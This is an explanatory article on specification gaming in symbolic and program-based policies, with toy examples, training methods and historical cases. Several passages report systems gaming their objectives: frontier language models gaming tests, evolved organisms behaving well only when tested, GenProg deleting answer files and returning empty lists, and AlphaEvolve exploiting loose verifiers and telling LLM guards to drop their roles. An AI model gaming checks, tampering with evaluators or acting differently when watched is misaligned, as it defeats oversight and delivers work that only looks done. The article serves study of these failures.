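# Specification gaming when policies are symbolic programs rather than neural networks

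## What does it mean for a program to game its specification?

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues wrote in *Specification gaming* (2020), a post from DeepMind. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game Coast Runners, rewarding it for hitting green blocks along the course. The agent stopped racing and went round in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, according to OpenAI's *faulty reward functions*.

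The boat's controller was a neural network, a large array of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. The definition also covers readable controllers, which are called symbolic policies. A decision tree, a short script or a finite-state controller (a machine that switches between a few named modes) can also meet an objective in the wrong way. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) lists trees, programs, first-order logic and linear maps among the forms that researchers treat as interpretable, and notes that people rate the interpretability of the same form differently depending on how many parameters it has.

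### Policies, returns and specifications

Most work on this subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

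A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value of a policy is its average return. In this setting, learning means searching for high-value policies.

The specification is the written objective used to train, search for or judge a policy. It may be a reward function, a logical formula or a set of tests. The intended objective is what the person who wrote the specification wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Skalse and colleagues distinguish a proxy reward from a true reward, and call the two hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward.

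*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. A robot that drives into a wall and scores nothing is incompetent, and one that finds a strange but welcome solution has done its job, so neither is gaming. By this standard, the problem is not limited to video games. Every frontier language model tested in the paper gamed its specification at least some of the time in most of eight settings.

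### A robot that earns a point per item

Russell and Norvig warned in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) that if a cleaning robot's success is measured by the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever robot will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up again. Animals can exploit a flawed measure too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes a captive dolphin that earned fish by bringing trash to its handler. The dolphin stowed the trash in a corner and tore off small pieces to trade one at a time.

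In a version of the robot's task small enough to work out exactly, twenty floor squares form a loop, and ten of them hold one item of dirt each. The robot starts on a dirty square and takes one action per step for 100 steps. `COLLECT` picks up the item on the current square. `NEXT` moves the robot one square along the loop. `DROP` releases an item from the bin onto the floor, and the designer included it so that the robot could empty its bin. The specification awards one point each time the robot executes `COLLECT` while its sensor `item_here` reads true.

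Here is a program that cleans:

```
def sweep(obs):
    if obs.item_here:
        return COLLECT
    else:
        return NEXT
```

And here is one that does not:

```
def churn(obs):
    if obs.item_here:
        return COLLECT
    else:
        return DROP
```

The `sweep` program picks up all ten items within 29 steps, earns 10 points, and then circles the clean room until time runs out. The `churn` program stays on its first square, where it picks up an item on every odd step and drops it on every even step, earning 50 points. Its last action, at step 100, is a `DROP`, so the run ends with all ten items on the floor, as it began.

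Discounting does not fix the design. `sweep` has to move after each `COLLECT`, so it can collect at most once every two steps, and `churn` collects at that rate forever. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, `churn` has a return of about 50.3 and `sweep` at most 9.2. Any search that ranks programs by return will rank `churn` above `sweep`.

The University of Washington's *Agents*, a set of course slides, raises two possible repairs for a vacuum agent with this flaw: a large penalty for dumping dirt and a small penalty for moving. In the twenty-square room, a penalty on `DROP` works only if it exceeds 0.8 points, since anything smaller leaves `churn` ahead. A penalty on movement widens the gap, because `sweep` moves 90 times in a run and `churn` never moves. A penalty of 0.1 per move cuts the score of `sweep` from 10 to 1 and leaves `churn` at 50. Russell and Norvig advised measuring how clean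 the floor is, though they conceded that this is harder than weighing the dirt.

The two programs differ only in their names and one word. Anyone who knows that the robot is supposed to clean can read `return DROP` and see that the robot puts dirt on the floor whenever it finds none. A neural network with the same behaviour would contain no such line, so an observer would have to watch it run to discover this.

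This example is easy to read, however, because it is five lines long and the name of each action describes its effect. Real programs are often harder to read. *Scheduling That Speaks*, a 2026 paper on programmatic scheduling policies, prints a rule that adds up five weighted quantities and compares the sum with zero to decide which scheduling heuristic to apply. A person can trace that branch by hand, which they couldn't do with a neural network, but it takes work to understand the combined effect of the weights. The paper leaves studies with human readers to future work.

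### A wrong goal under a right specification

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when its specification is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents generally ignored it and still ran to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going to the coin.

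Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a rule that works in training but pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires the system to keep its capabilities in the new situation, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from a simple loss of competence. It does not require the system to represent a goal internally or "desire" to pursue it, so the concept applies to programs as well as networks.

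One of their examples involves no deep learning. An assistant learns to book flights by searching for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce a user's past choices. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 also fit those choices perfectly, and an assistant that settles on them will book expensive night flights. The policy misgeneralizes even though it is three numbers with plain meanings, and a reader could spot the error by looking at the sign of the cost weight.

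Suppose the cleaning robot's designer correctly rewards a clean floor, but the dirt in every training room lies along the walls. A program that follows the wall and collects the dirt it meets will score perfectly in those rooms and fail in a room with dirt in the middle. We can tell this failure from gaming by scoring the bad behaviour under the specification. The wall-follower's score falls sharply when it leaves dirt behind, whereas `churn` still scores 50 while it misbehaves. The designer has to rewrite the reward to fix `churn`, but can fix the wall-follower by training in more varied rooms. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got much better behaviour once just 2 percent of training levels had randomly placed coins.

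Watching an agent is not enough to tell whether its reward or its training is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching exercise on a five-by-five grid with a goal worth 10 points and two pits that end the episode. If students change the pit's reward from −10 to +5, the agent dives into pits because it has explored too little, although the best policy is still to walk to the goal. If they raise the pit's reward to +20, the behaviour looks the same, but diving into pits is now the best policy and the reward itself is at fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that faults can also combine, since a system may generalize badly from a goal that its designer specified imperfectly.

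The distinction matters because much of the evidence for readable policies concerns misgeneralization. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains decision trees directly. In a small grid world with lava, where the goal stayed in the top right corner throughout training, SYMPOL's tree solved the task. But its branches amounted to following the wall and avoiding lava, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reported a similar shortcut in Pong. The computer opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

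The reward was correct in both cases. These results show that a person can spot a mistaken rule by reading it, and this skill plausibly carries over to exploits. But the reader of the SYMPOL tree could compare it with a task description that mentions a goal square, which makes a tree that only follows walls look wrong. `churn` looks excellent when compared with its specification, so only a reader who knows the unwritten intention will object to it.

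Researchers use these terms loosely. Delfosse and colleagues call their Pong case "goal misalignment", and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking.

### Where specification and intention can part

A specification refers to things in the world through sensors and definitions, rests on assumptions about the world, and depends on software to compute the score. Any of these can create a gap between what the author wrote and what the author wanted.

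| Place of the gap | What belongs there | How the cleaning robot could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or formula | The written objective itself | Each collected item earns a point, so the robot drops items and collects them again |
| Labelling function | The map from states of the world to the basic facts that an objective can mention, such as "the floor is clean" | "Clean" means that the camera detects no dirt, so the robot covers the lens |
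| Assumptions about the environment | What the designer takes for granted about how the world behaves | The designer assumes that dirt stays in the bag; the robot punctures the bag and collects the same dirt for ever |
| Evaluator or interface | The code that runs the policy and computes its score, and the channel between the two | The robot's script overwrites the variable that stores its score |

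Krakovna and colleagues give a clear example of a faulty reward. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

The covered lens example goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which an office robot rewarded for seeing no messes closes its eyes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, describes a milder variant in which a home robot that minimizes visible clutter could push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Labels should be treated separately because formal objectives depend on the world only through them. This is true both of linear temporal logic, a language for statements such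 as "eventually the floor is clean", and of reward machines, which are finite-state machines that give reward as labelled events occur.

The punctured bag example comes from *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case of a false assumption, in which a simulated robot that was meant to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to the designer's mistaken beliefs about the simulator's physics, and note that a designer may never have put such beliefs into words.

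Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a memory error, in the code of its evaluator, the reward function. They also observe that every reward "must be computed somewhere", so there is something physical to tamper with.

Other papers divide the subject in similar ways. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) bases its proposed safety guarantees on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and an error in any of the three would undermine the guarantee. Wang and colleagues sort exploits in large language models by whether they involve surface features, reasoning shortcuts, the evaluator or the environment. Their environment category includes rewritten tests and tampered rewards, which fall under the evaluator in the table above.

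These categories overlap. One can blame `churn` on a reward that counts the wrong thing, on the false assumption that nobody collects an item twice, or on an interface that permits `DROP` in the middle of the room. Each explanation suggests a different repair: rewarding a clean floor, tagging the items, or keeping the bin locked except at the dock.

### Two views of what readable code buys

On one view, symbolic policies expose exploits because a program's exploit is visible in its text, while a network's may go unnoticed until someone tests it in the right conditions. The SYMPOL paper argues this way about its wall-follower, noting that neural policies failed in the same way but that finding this out would have taken outside tools or purpose-built tests. If the argument carries over to gaming, a person who reads `return DROP` can reject the program before it runs on a real floor.

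The rival view is that readability moves the difficulty of checking a policy into the specification, which may be as hard to check as the network was. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) gives a small example from FrozenLake, a grid game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Under its formula, the agent must reach the goal, avoid holes and, if a certain event ever happens, perform a reset afterwards. One successful path triggers the event and then resets, while another avoids the event and so never needs to reset. Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same reward, and whether the second is acceptable depends on why someone wrote the reset clause. Wang and colleagues raise a related worry that unit tests and answer-checkers for language models are narrow, although people often assume that such programmatic checks resist gaming.

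Reading the policy will catch many exploits if, in practice, most of them take the form of odd instructions, but the policy may look correct if they mostly arise from labels, assumptions and scoring code. For example, if the starting square of the cleaning robot's loop has a glossy tile whose reflection makes `item_here` always read true, the `sweep` program stays there and executes `COLLECT` 100 times. It earns 100 points, twice what `churn` earns, and cleans nothing beyond that first square. Its five lines are unchanged, so someone would have to compare the sensor's readings with the floor to find the fault.

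## How are readable policies learned from rewards?

Once a designer has written a reward, a computer can search for a program that earns a lot of it. This is harder than training a neural network by gradient descent, in which the computer adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that raises the reward. It can't adjust a program this way because there is no halfway point between `NEXT` and `DROP`. *SPOT* (2025) explains that even when the policy must be a decision tree, finding the best one is generally NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

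Researchers either train a network on the reward and then fit a program to imitate it, or optimise the program directly for reward. The main imitation methods date from 2018 and are still used, but much of the work from 2025 and 2026 optimises the program directly, often with a language model writing the code. The choice affects what someone can learn about specification gaming by reading the program. With imitation, the program may lack an exploit that the network learned, or contain one that the network doesn't have.

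### Fitting a program to a network

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced neurally directed program search and tried it on TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The designer starts by writing a sketch, a grammar that fixes which programs the search may consider. Their sketch allowed programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard engineering device that sets an action from the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change. The search then follows these steps:

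1. Train a neural network on the reward, and record its sensor readings and actions during a lap.
2. List short programs that the sketch allows, tune their constants to match the network's actions, and drive the closest matches round the track. The one with the highest reward becomes the starting program.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and record what the network would have done at each point.
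4. Look through programs with a similar structure, and pick the one whose actions come closest to the network's on the recorded data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 is there because an imperfect program soon reaches places where the network never drove. When Verma and colleagues left it out, the search reached its twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could finish the race.

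One of the programs they found controls acceleration. Rewritten with plainer names, it looks like this:

```
def accelerate(track_pos, rpm, last_rpm, recent_rpms):
    target = 0.44 if -0.001 < track_pos < 0.001 else 0.40
    return (3.97 * (target - rpm)
            + 0.01 * sum(target - r for r in recent_rpms)
            + 48.79 * (last_rpm - rpm))
```

The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors and sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. On the easier of two tracks, the programmatic driver averaged 61.56 seconds per lap, compared with 54.27 for the neural network. On the harder track, it took 158.87 seconds, compared with 109.66 for the network.

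The reward mainly affects the network here. It affects the program only by selecting where the search starts and determining when it stops. In between, the search looks for programs that imitate the network.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) applied the same idea to decision trees. Fitting a readable policy to a trained network in this way is called distillation. The paper's method, VIPER, runs the network, records the action it takes in each state, and fits a tree to these examples. It then runs the tree, records which action the network would choose in each state the tree visits, adds these examples to the earlier ones, and fits a new tree to all of them. VIPER repeats this process many times and keeps the tree that performs best.

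VIPER also concentrates on the states where a mistake is expensive. Let V(s) be the reward that the network can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) the reward it can expect if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual. VIPER samples each state in proportion to

V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible action there. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, a state in which the pole is about to fall gets a large weight, and one in which any action will do gets almost none. This keeps the trees small. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play the video game Pong perfectly, whereas imitation without the weighting needed 7,967.

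A decision tree can earn the same reward as the network it was distilled from and still behave differently. In a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues distilled a network into a tree with 31 nodes, and both got the maximum score of 250 in tests. Using an automatic solver, they then found that the tree's paddle oscillates and may miss when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The network did not have this fault, though the researchers could not tell whether it had others.

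The opposite can happen with an exploit. Suppose the cleaning robot also has a sensor `room_clean`, each run lasts 50 steps, and the last dirty square is the final one on the loop. A network learns to clean the room and then repeatedly drop an item and pick it up again until the run ends. In the first 29 steps it makes 19 moves and 10 collections. In the remaining 21 it makes 11 drops and 10 more collections, which brings its score to 20.

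The designer then fits a tree with a single question to this run. The best question is `item_here`, which leaves 11 errors, while `room_clean` would leave 19. On squares without an item, the network moved 19 times and dropped dirt 11 times, so the tree outputs `NEXT` there, which makes it identical to `sweep`. If the designer deploys the tree, the exploit is gone. But if the designer deploys the network and uses the tree to explain it, the explanation omits the exploit, which is what the reader needed to know about. The score falls from 20 to 10, but the designer could easily attribute the drop to the usual loss from simplification.

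Distillation is still in use. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with distilled rules and prune them, because the rules are often too complex for people to follow. They test each candidate edit by running the policy again and measuring its return, along with rough measures of readability. The reward therefore shapes the policy a second time during pruning, which is likely to keep a branch that earns reward through an exploit and remove one that serves the designer's intention but earns nothing.

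### Training the program directly

*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles* (Qiu and Zhu, 2022) removes the neural teacher by making the choice between programs gradual. The method builds a tree of all the programs that a grammar allows up to a certain depth, and gives each choice in the grammar a weight. At first the policy is a blend of these programs. Training alternates between improving the constants inside the programs and improving the weights, using the reward for both. At the end, the method keeps the most heavily weighted choice at each point, which leaves a single program, and trains that program's constants on the reward again.

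The reward therefore optimises the final program as well as the blend, but two features make these programs harder to read. An `if` statement mixes its two branches in proportions that depend on how strongly the condition holds, rather than choosing one outright. Some of the programs also call neural networks. In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze, and the program's first branch was 95 percent "go up" and 5 percent "go left". Qiu and Zhu had trained a network for each of these skills beforehand. A person can read which skill the program uses and when, but can't see an exploit inside a skill by reading the program.

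SYMPOL, the tree-training method from *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoids both problems. It trains an ordinary decision tree in which each question compares one feature with one threshold. A yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient, so SYMPOL computes each answer with a smooth S-shaped function and then rounds it to 0 or 1. Because of the rounding, the tree follows one branch at each question when it acts in the environment. When adjusting the thresholds, SYMPOL ignores the rounding and uses the slope of the smooth function, a technique called a straight-through operator.

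The rest is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for training networks. A separate neural network estimates how well the policy is doing during training, but it isn't used to choose actions afterwards. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) presents the same approach as part of a broader method that also covers tabular data.

The SYMPOL paper used Cohen's D to measure how much reward each method lost between training and use. Cohen's D is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, and values above 0.8 count as large.

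| Policy that people read | Cohen's D | Average number of nodes |
|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | −0.019 | 50.5 |
| Tree distilled from a network, depth 5 | 3.449 | 60.3 |
| Tree distilled from a network, depth 8 | 2.527 | 291.6 |
| "Soft" tree, made discrete after training | 3.126 | 16.5 |

The teacher network had a value of only 0.306 before distillation, and the soft trees had 0.040 before they were made discrete, so most of the loss comes from the conversion. The distilled trees came from a simpler procedure than VIPER, but the SYMPOL paper reports that the two procedures perform similarly when the trees are small.

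Cohen's D compares rewards and does not measure differences in behaviour, so the simplified Pong tree would have looked perfect. SYMPOL has a better guarantee than its score of −0.019, because people read the same tree that the reward trained. The researchers prune this tree, but they remove only paths that it could never take or that make no difference.

Trees trained directly can perform much worse than a neural network. On a lunar-lander game, SYMPOL's trees averaged −57, better than the distilled trees (−197 and −150) but far below the network's 241. On some easier tasks, the distilled trees did slightly better than SYMPOL's.

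### Letting a language model write the policy

A language model can propose whole programs, which removes the need for gradients. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a lunar-lander game, where the policy reads the craft's position, speed and angle and decides which engine to fire. GPT-4o wrote an initial population of Python functions. The researchers ran each one for ten episodes and used its average reward as its fitness. They then showed the fitter programs to GPT-4o, which modified and combined them to produce the next generation.

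The feedback in the prompt made a large difference to the scores. With about 45 calls to the model, two strategies that gave it little information about failures averaged 9.1 and 6.2 points. A third, EvoEngineer, added episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task, and averaged 66.6.

Guo and colleagues then extended EvoEngineer to about 200 calls, which used roughly a million simulator steps, and compared the result with a network that PPO had trained for as long:

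| Policy | Average reward | Success rate | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 143.6 | 70% | 59 lines of Python |
| PPO network | 214 | 60% | About 10,000 parameters |

The evolved program has three phases that depend on altitude. At high altitude, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set speed, and otherwise corrects the tilt.

The higher success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. An episode counts as a success if its reward reaches 200, so the success rate is calculated from the same reward and doesn't independently confirm that the craft landed. If seven episodes in ten scored at least 200 and the average was 143.6, the other three averaged at most 12, far below the threshold. If the success rates come from ten episodes each, as the fitness scores do, the two policies differ by only one successful episode.

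Later systems combine language models with other kinds of search. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), the model writes complete controllers for Atari games and revises them after each game. In one Pong run, it changed the paddle's target from the ball's current position to its predicted position five steps ahead, and the score rose from −8 to +18. Many revisions made the program worse, and 72 percent of games scored below the best so far in their run, so the system keeps the highest-scoring program.

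For simulated robots, the language model in this system writes only a list of quantities to compute, such as the body's posture or a rhythmic timing signal. A random search then fits the table of numbers that turns these quantities into motor commands. A reader can tell what each quantity means, but the behaviour also depends on the fitted numbers.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, searched for programs to control the rolling of hot steel. Their prompt included the source code of the reward function. The best program scored 55.5 across the eight jobs used in the search, against 41.0 for a simple hand-written controller.

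All these systems score the readable program itself and use its reward to decide whether to keep it. The table compares these systems with the earlier routes.

| Route | What the reward optimises | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|
| Neurally directed program search | Mainly a network; the reward also picks the starting program and stops the search | A program that imitates the network |
| VIPER | A network, whose reward estimates then weight the training examples | A tree that imitates the network |
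| Differentiable programs | A blend of programs, then the one selected | The selected program, which may call networks |
| SYMPOL | The tree | The same tree without its redundant paths |
| Language-model search | The code, by keeping high scorers | The same code, sometimes with a table of fitted numbers |

### What the reward leaves out

None of these methods uses any information about the designer's intention beyond the reward. With the cleaning robot's reward, a network that trains successfully will learn to drop dirt, and a program that imitates it well will do the same. SYMPOL will raise the probability of `DROP` because `DROP` leads to more points. An evolutionary search that generates both `sweep` and `churn` will keep `churn`.

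Bastani and colleagues encountered a mild version of this in the cart-pole task. Their network and their tree both earned the maximum reward of 200, but neither was stable in the engineering sense, which requires the pole to settle towards upright. The reward had only required the pole to stay above a certain height. To get a stable tree, they trained it on a classical controller with stability guarantees instead of the network. The improvement came from the designers, who knew they wanted stability and expressed that through their choice of teacher.

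The newer systems follow their rewards just as closely. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, the controller for a simulated humanoid earned a return of 472.92 but finished 0.44 metres behind its starting point, because the reward includes a bonus for every step the figure survives. Siboni and colleagues' best program broke the rolling mill's force and torque limits 13 times in 81 test jobs, while the hand-written controller broke them 4 times. Their reward penalised violations but did not forbid them, so a program could break the limits and still earn a higher total reward.

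Even when a language model proposes the programs, the score still determines which ones survive. The model has read a great deal about what people want from a lunar lander or a steel mill, which can influence what it proposes, and a model that understands the task may never suggest `churn`. But if the prompt contains the reward's source code, it exposes any loophole in the reward to the model, along with the legitimate ways to score.

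In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues (2026) also used a language model for scoring. Their system controls a robot arm solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and an agent doing household tasks. Success in these tasks comes only after many correct steps, so it gives the search little guidance. A language model therefore writes several candidate evaluators, programs that turn a recorded run into a score with detailed feedback. Several language-model judgments select one by majority vote, and the system freezes it after a few rounds of revision. The search for policies then uses this evaluator's score, while the system records the true success rate only for reporting.

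This worked well in their tests, and searches with unrevised evaluators solved neither task. However, the judges compare the evaluators only on runs of the initial policy, not on the stronger policies that the search later produces to maximise an evaluator's score, which is where a loophole would show. Anyone checking such a system has to read the evaluator as well as the policy.

Symbolic policies have sometimes seemed to behave more sensibly than networks trained on the same reward. In Verma and colleagues' experiments, the programs finished laps on tracks they had never seen, while the networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs were safer only because they drove more slowly. They halved the weight on forward speed in the reward and trained new networks. Of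 30 networks, 13 learned to complete the easier training track. Of those, 76 percent also finished one unseen track and 69 percent finished the other. On the harder training track, only 4 of 15 learned to finish a lap, but all 4 also finished both of its test tracks.

Rajabpour and colleagues concluded that neural networks tend to optimise a given reward better than programs do, and conjectured that programs would also crash if the search found faster ones. If this is right, some of the good behaviour of symbolic policies comes from weak optimisation. A stronger search may find exploits that a weak one misses, and language models are making program search much stronger.

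## Have searches that output programs gamed their objectives?

Searches that output programs have gamed their objectives since at least the early 1980s. In each case below, a computer searched for programs and kept the ones that scored well, and some of those raised their scores without doing what the researchers wanted. Most of them are sorting routines, software patches or mathematical searches, and few are policies that control a machine.

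All these programs were readable from the start, so the way people noticed the exploits is evidence of how much readable code helps in practice.

### Early cases

Douglas Lenat built EURISKO to discover useful heuristics, rules of thumb written as small pieces of code. The system gave each heuristic a numerical worth and raised it when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat described a new heuristic that quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. He couldn't see what was so good about it until he monitored it and found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the system made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could modify EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added, so Lenat put a small part of the system in a protected layer that the rest could not change.

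*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and artificial organisms. One comes from Robert Feldt, who in 1997 evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Programs scored well if they stopped the aircraft with little mechanical stress on the hook, cable and pilot.

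Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The programs were producing forces so large that their values overflowed to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress and gave perfect scores to programs that would have caused terrible landings.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are programs that copy themselves and compete for computer time, withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that made them copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

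Copying rates in the population stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. Ofria discovered he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

Performing certain tasks sped up an organism's copying. When Ofria randomised the inputs, some organisms evolved to perform these tasks only part of the time, and one that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally fixed the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors. His test results had looked fine throughout, and he noticed the exploit only because he was also measuring the population outside the test.

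### Repairs that passed their tests

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. The user supplies a set of tests, and a candidate's fitness is the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. As Lehman and colleagues report, GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. In Python, the repair would look like this:

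```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list passes the test because it contains no two numbers in the wrong order. A test that also compared the items in the output with those in the input would have rejected it.

In other experiments, the evaluator compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers inspected them and found they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with the files missing, the evaluator gave that candidate and all the others a perfect score. Reading one of the other high scorers would have shown that it didn't work but would not have explained its score, because the code responsible was in a different program.

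A third project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none. In all three cases, the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

These exploits are easy to recognise once someone looks. A patch can also pass every test and look reasonable but break something the tests don't cover, which researchers call patch overfitting. GenProg's developers reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Most of the patches did not even pass the supplied tests, and had been accepted because the scripts that ran the tests contained errors. GenProg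 had produced correct patches for only two of the bugs.

The great majority of the patches had the same effect as deleting some of the program's functionality, and some introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues then built a system called Kali that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches as each of the earlier systems.

In this case, a perfect score did not reveal the problem, because a good repair also passes all its tests. A separate team had to rerun the patches and work out what they did.

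### AlphaEvolve and loose verifiers

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve improved on the best known results for several of them, but they also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search found loopholes in the evaluator instead of genuine solutions.

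AlphaEvolve gamed its objective on the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried. They asked for a function that would make a certain ratio of integrals as large as possible, and their evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. Numerical integration uses a function's values at a limited number of points, so it can be badly wrong when the function varies sharply between them. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and in every run it eventually produced a highly irregular one with an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues write that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step size, which had worked well on similar problems.

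Another problem concerned how small a network's share of all possible triangles can be, given its share of all possible edges between points. Mathematicians already know the answer, which forms a curve. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for 100 networks, plotted each one by its two shares, and joined neighbouring points with straight lines. A smaller area under the lines earned a better score. AlphaEvolve soon produced an area smaller than the one under the true curve.

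The flaw was in the straight lines, because the true curve bulges above them between certain corners. A very large network made of two equal groups, with every possible edge between the groups and none inside them, has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles. With three equal groups, the edge density is 2/3 and the triangle density is 2/9. At an edge density of 7/12, the straight line between these two points gives a triangle density of 0.111, but the true minimum is about 0.119. AlphaEvolve's programs had placed their points so that the lines cut off as much of each bulge as possible.

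To fix this, the researchers used a known limit on how steeply the curve can rise. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. This area can't be smaller than the area under the true curve. With only the two networks above, for example, the new method estimates the minimum at 7/12 as 0.222, so a program has to supply more networks to improve its score. The search then converged on the correct curve.

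Georgiev and colleagues did not tell the language model what problem it was working on, because they expected that doing so would make the task too easy. The prompt asked only for 100 lists of numbers, so the model had only the score to guide it.

In two further experiments, the evaluator itself contained a cheap language model. In one, a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to question a model that knew the function and was instructed not to reveal it. The model sometimes revealed the function in its answers, and the best programs became efficient at getting it to do so. The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other answer as "yes". This worked better, although the model often answered incorrectly.

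The other experiment used a logic puzzle about three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies, and one who is truthful only about a particular door. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening one of three doors, which hid $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played the guards, and the program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

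Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110. It earned only $83 on average, because the models playing the guards made mistakes on the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs told the guards to abandon their roles and answer truthfully, and the average rose to $110.

Reading the program is much more informative here than checking its score. A perfect strategy with competent guards would also have earned $110, so the final score looks right. But the exploit is plain from the text of the questions, and the model even wrote comments in the code describing the guards as the main obstacle.

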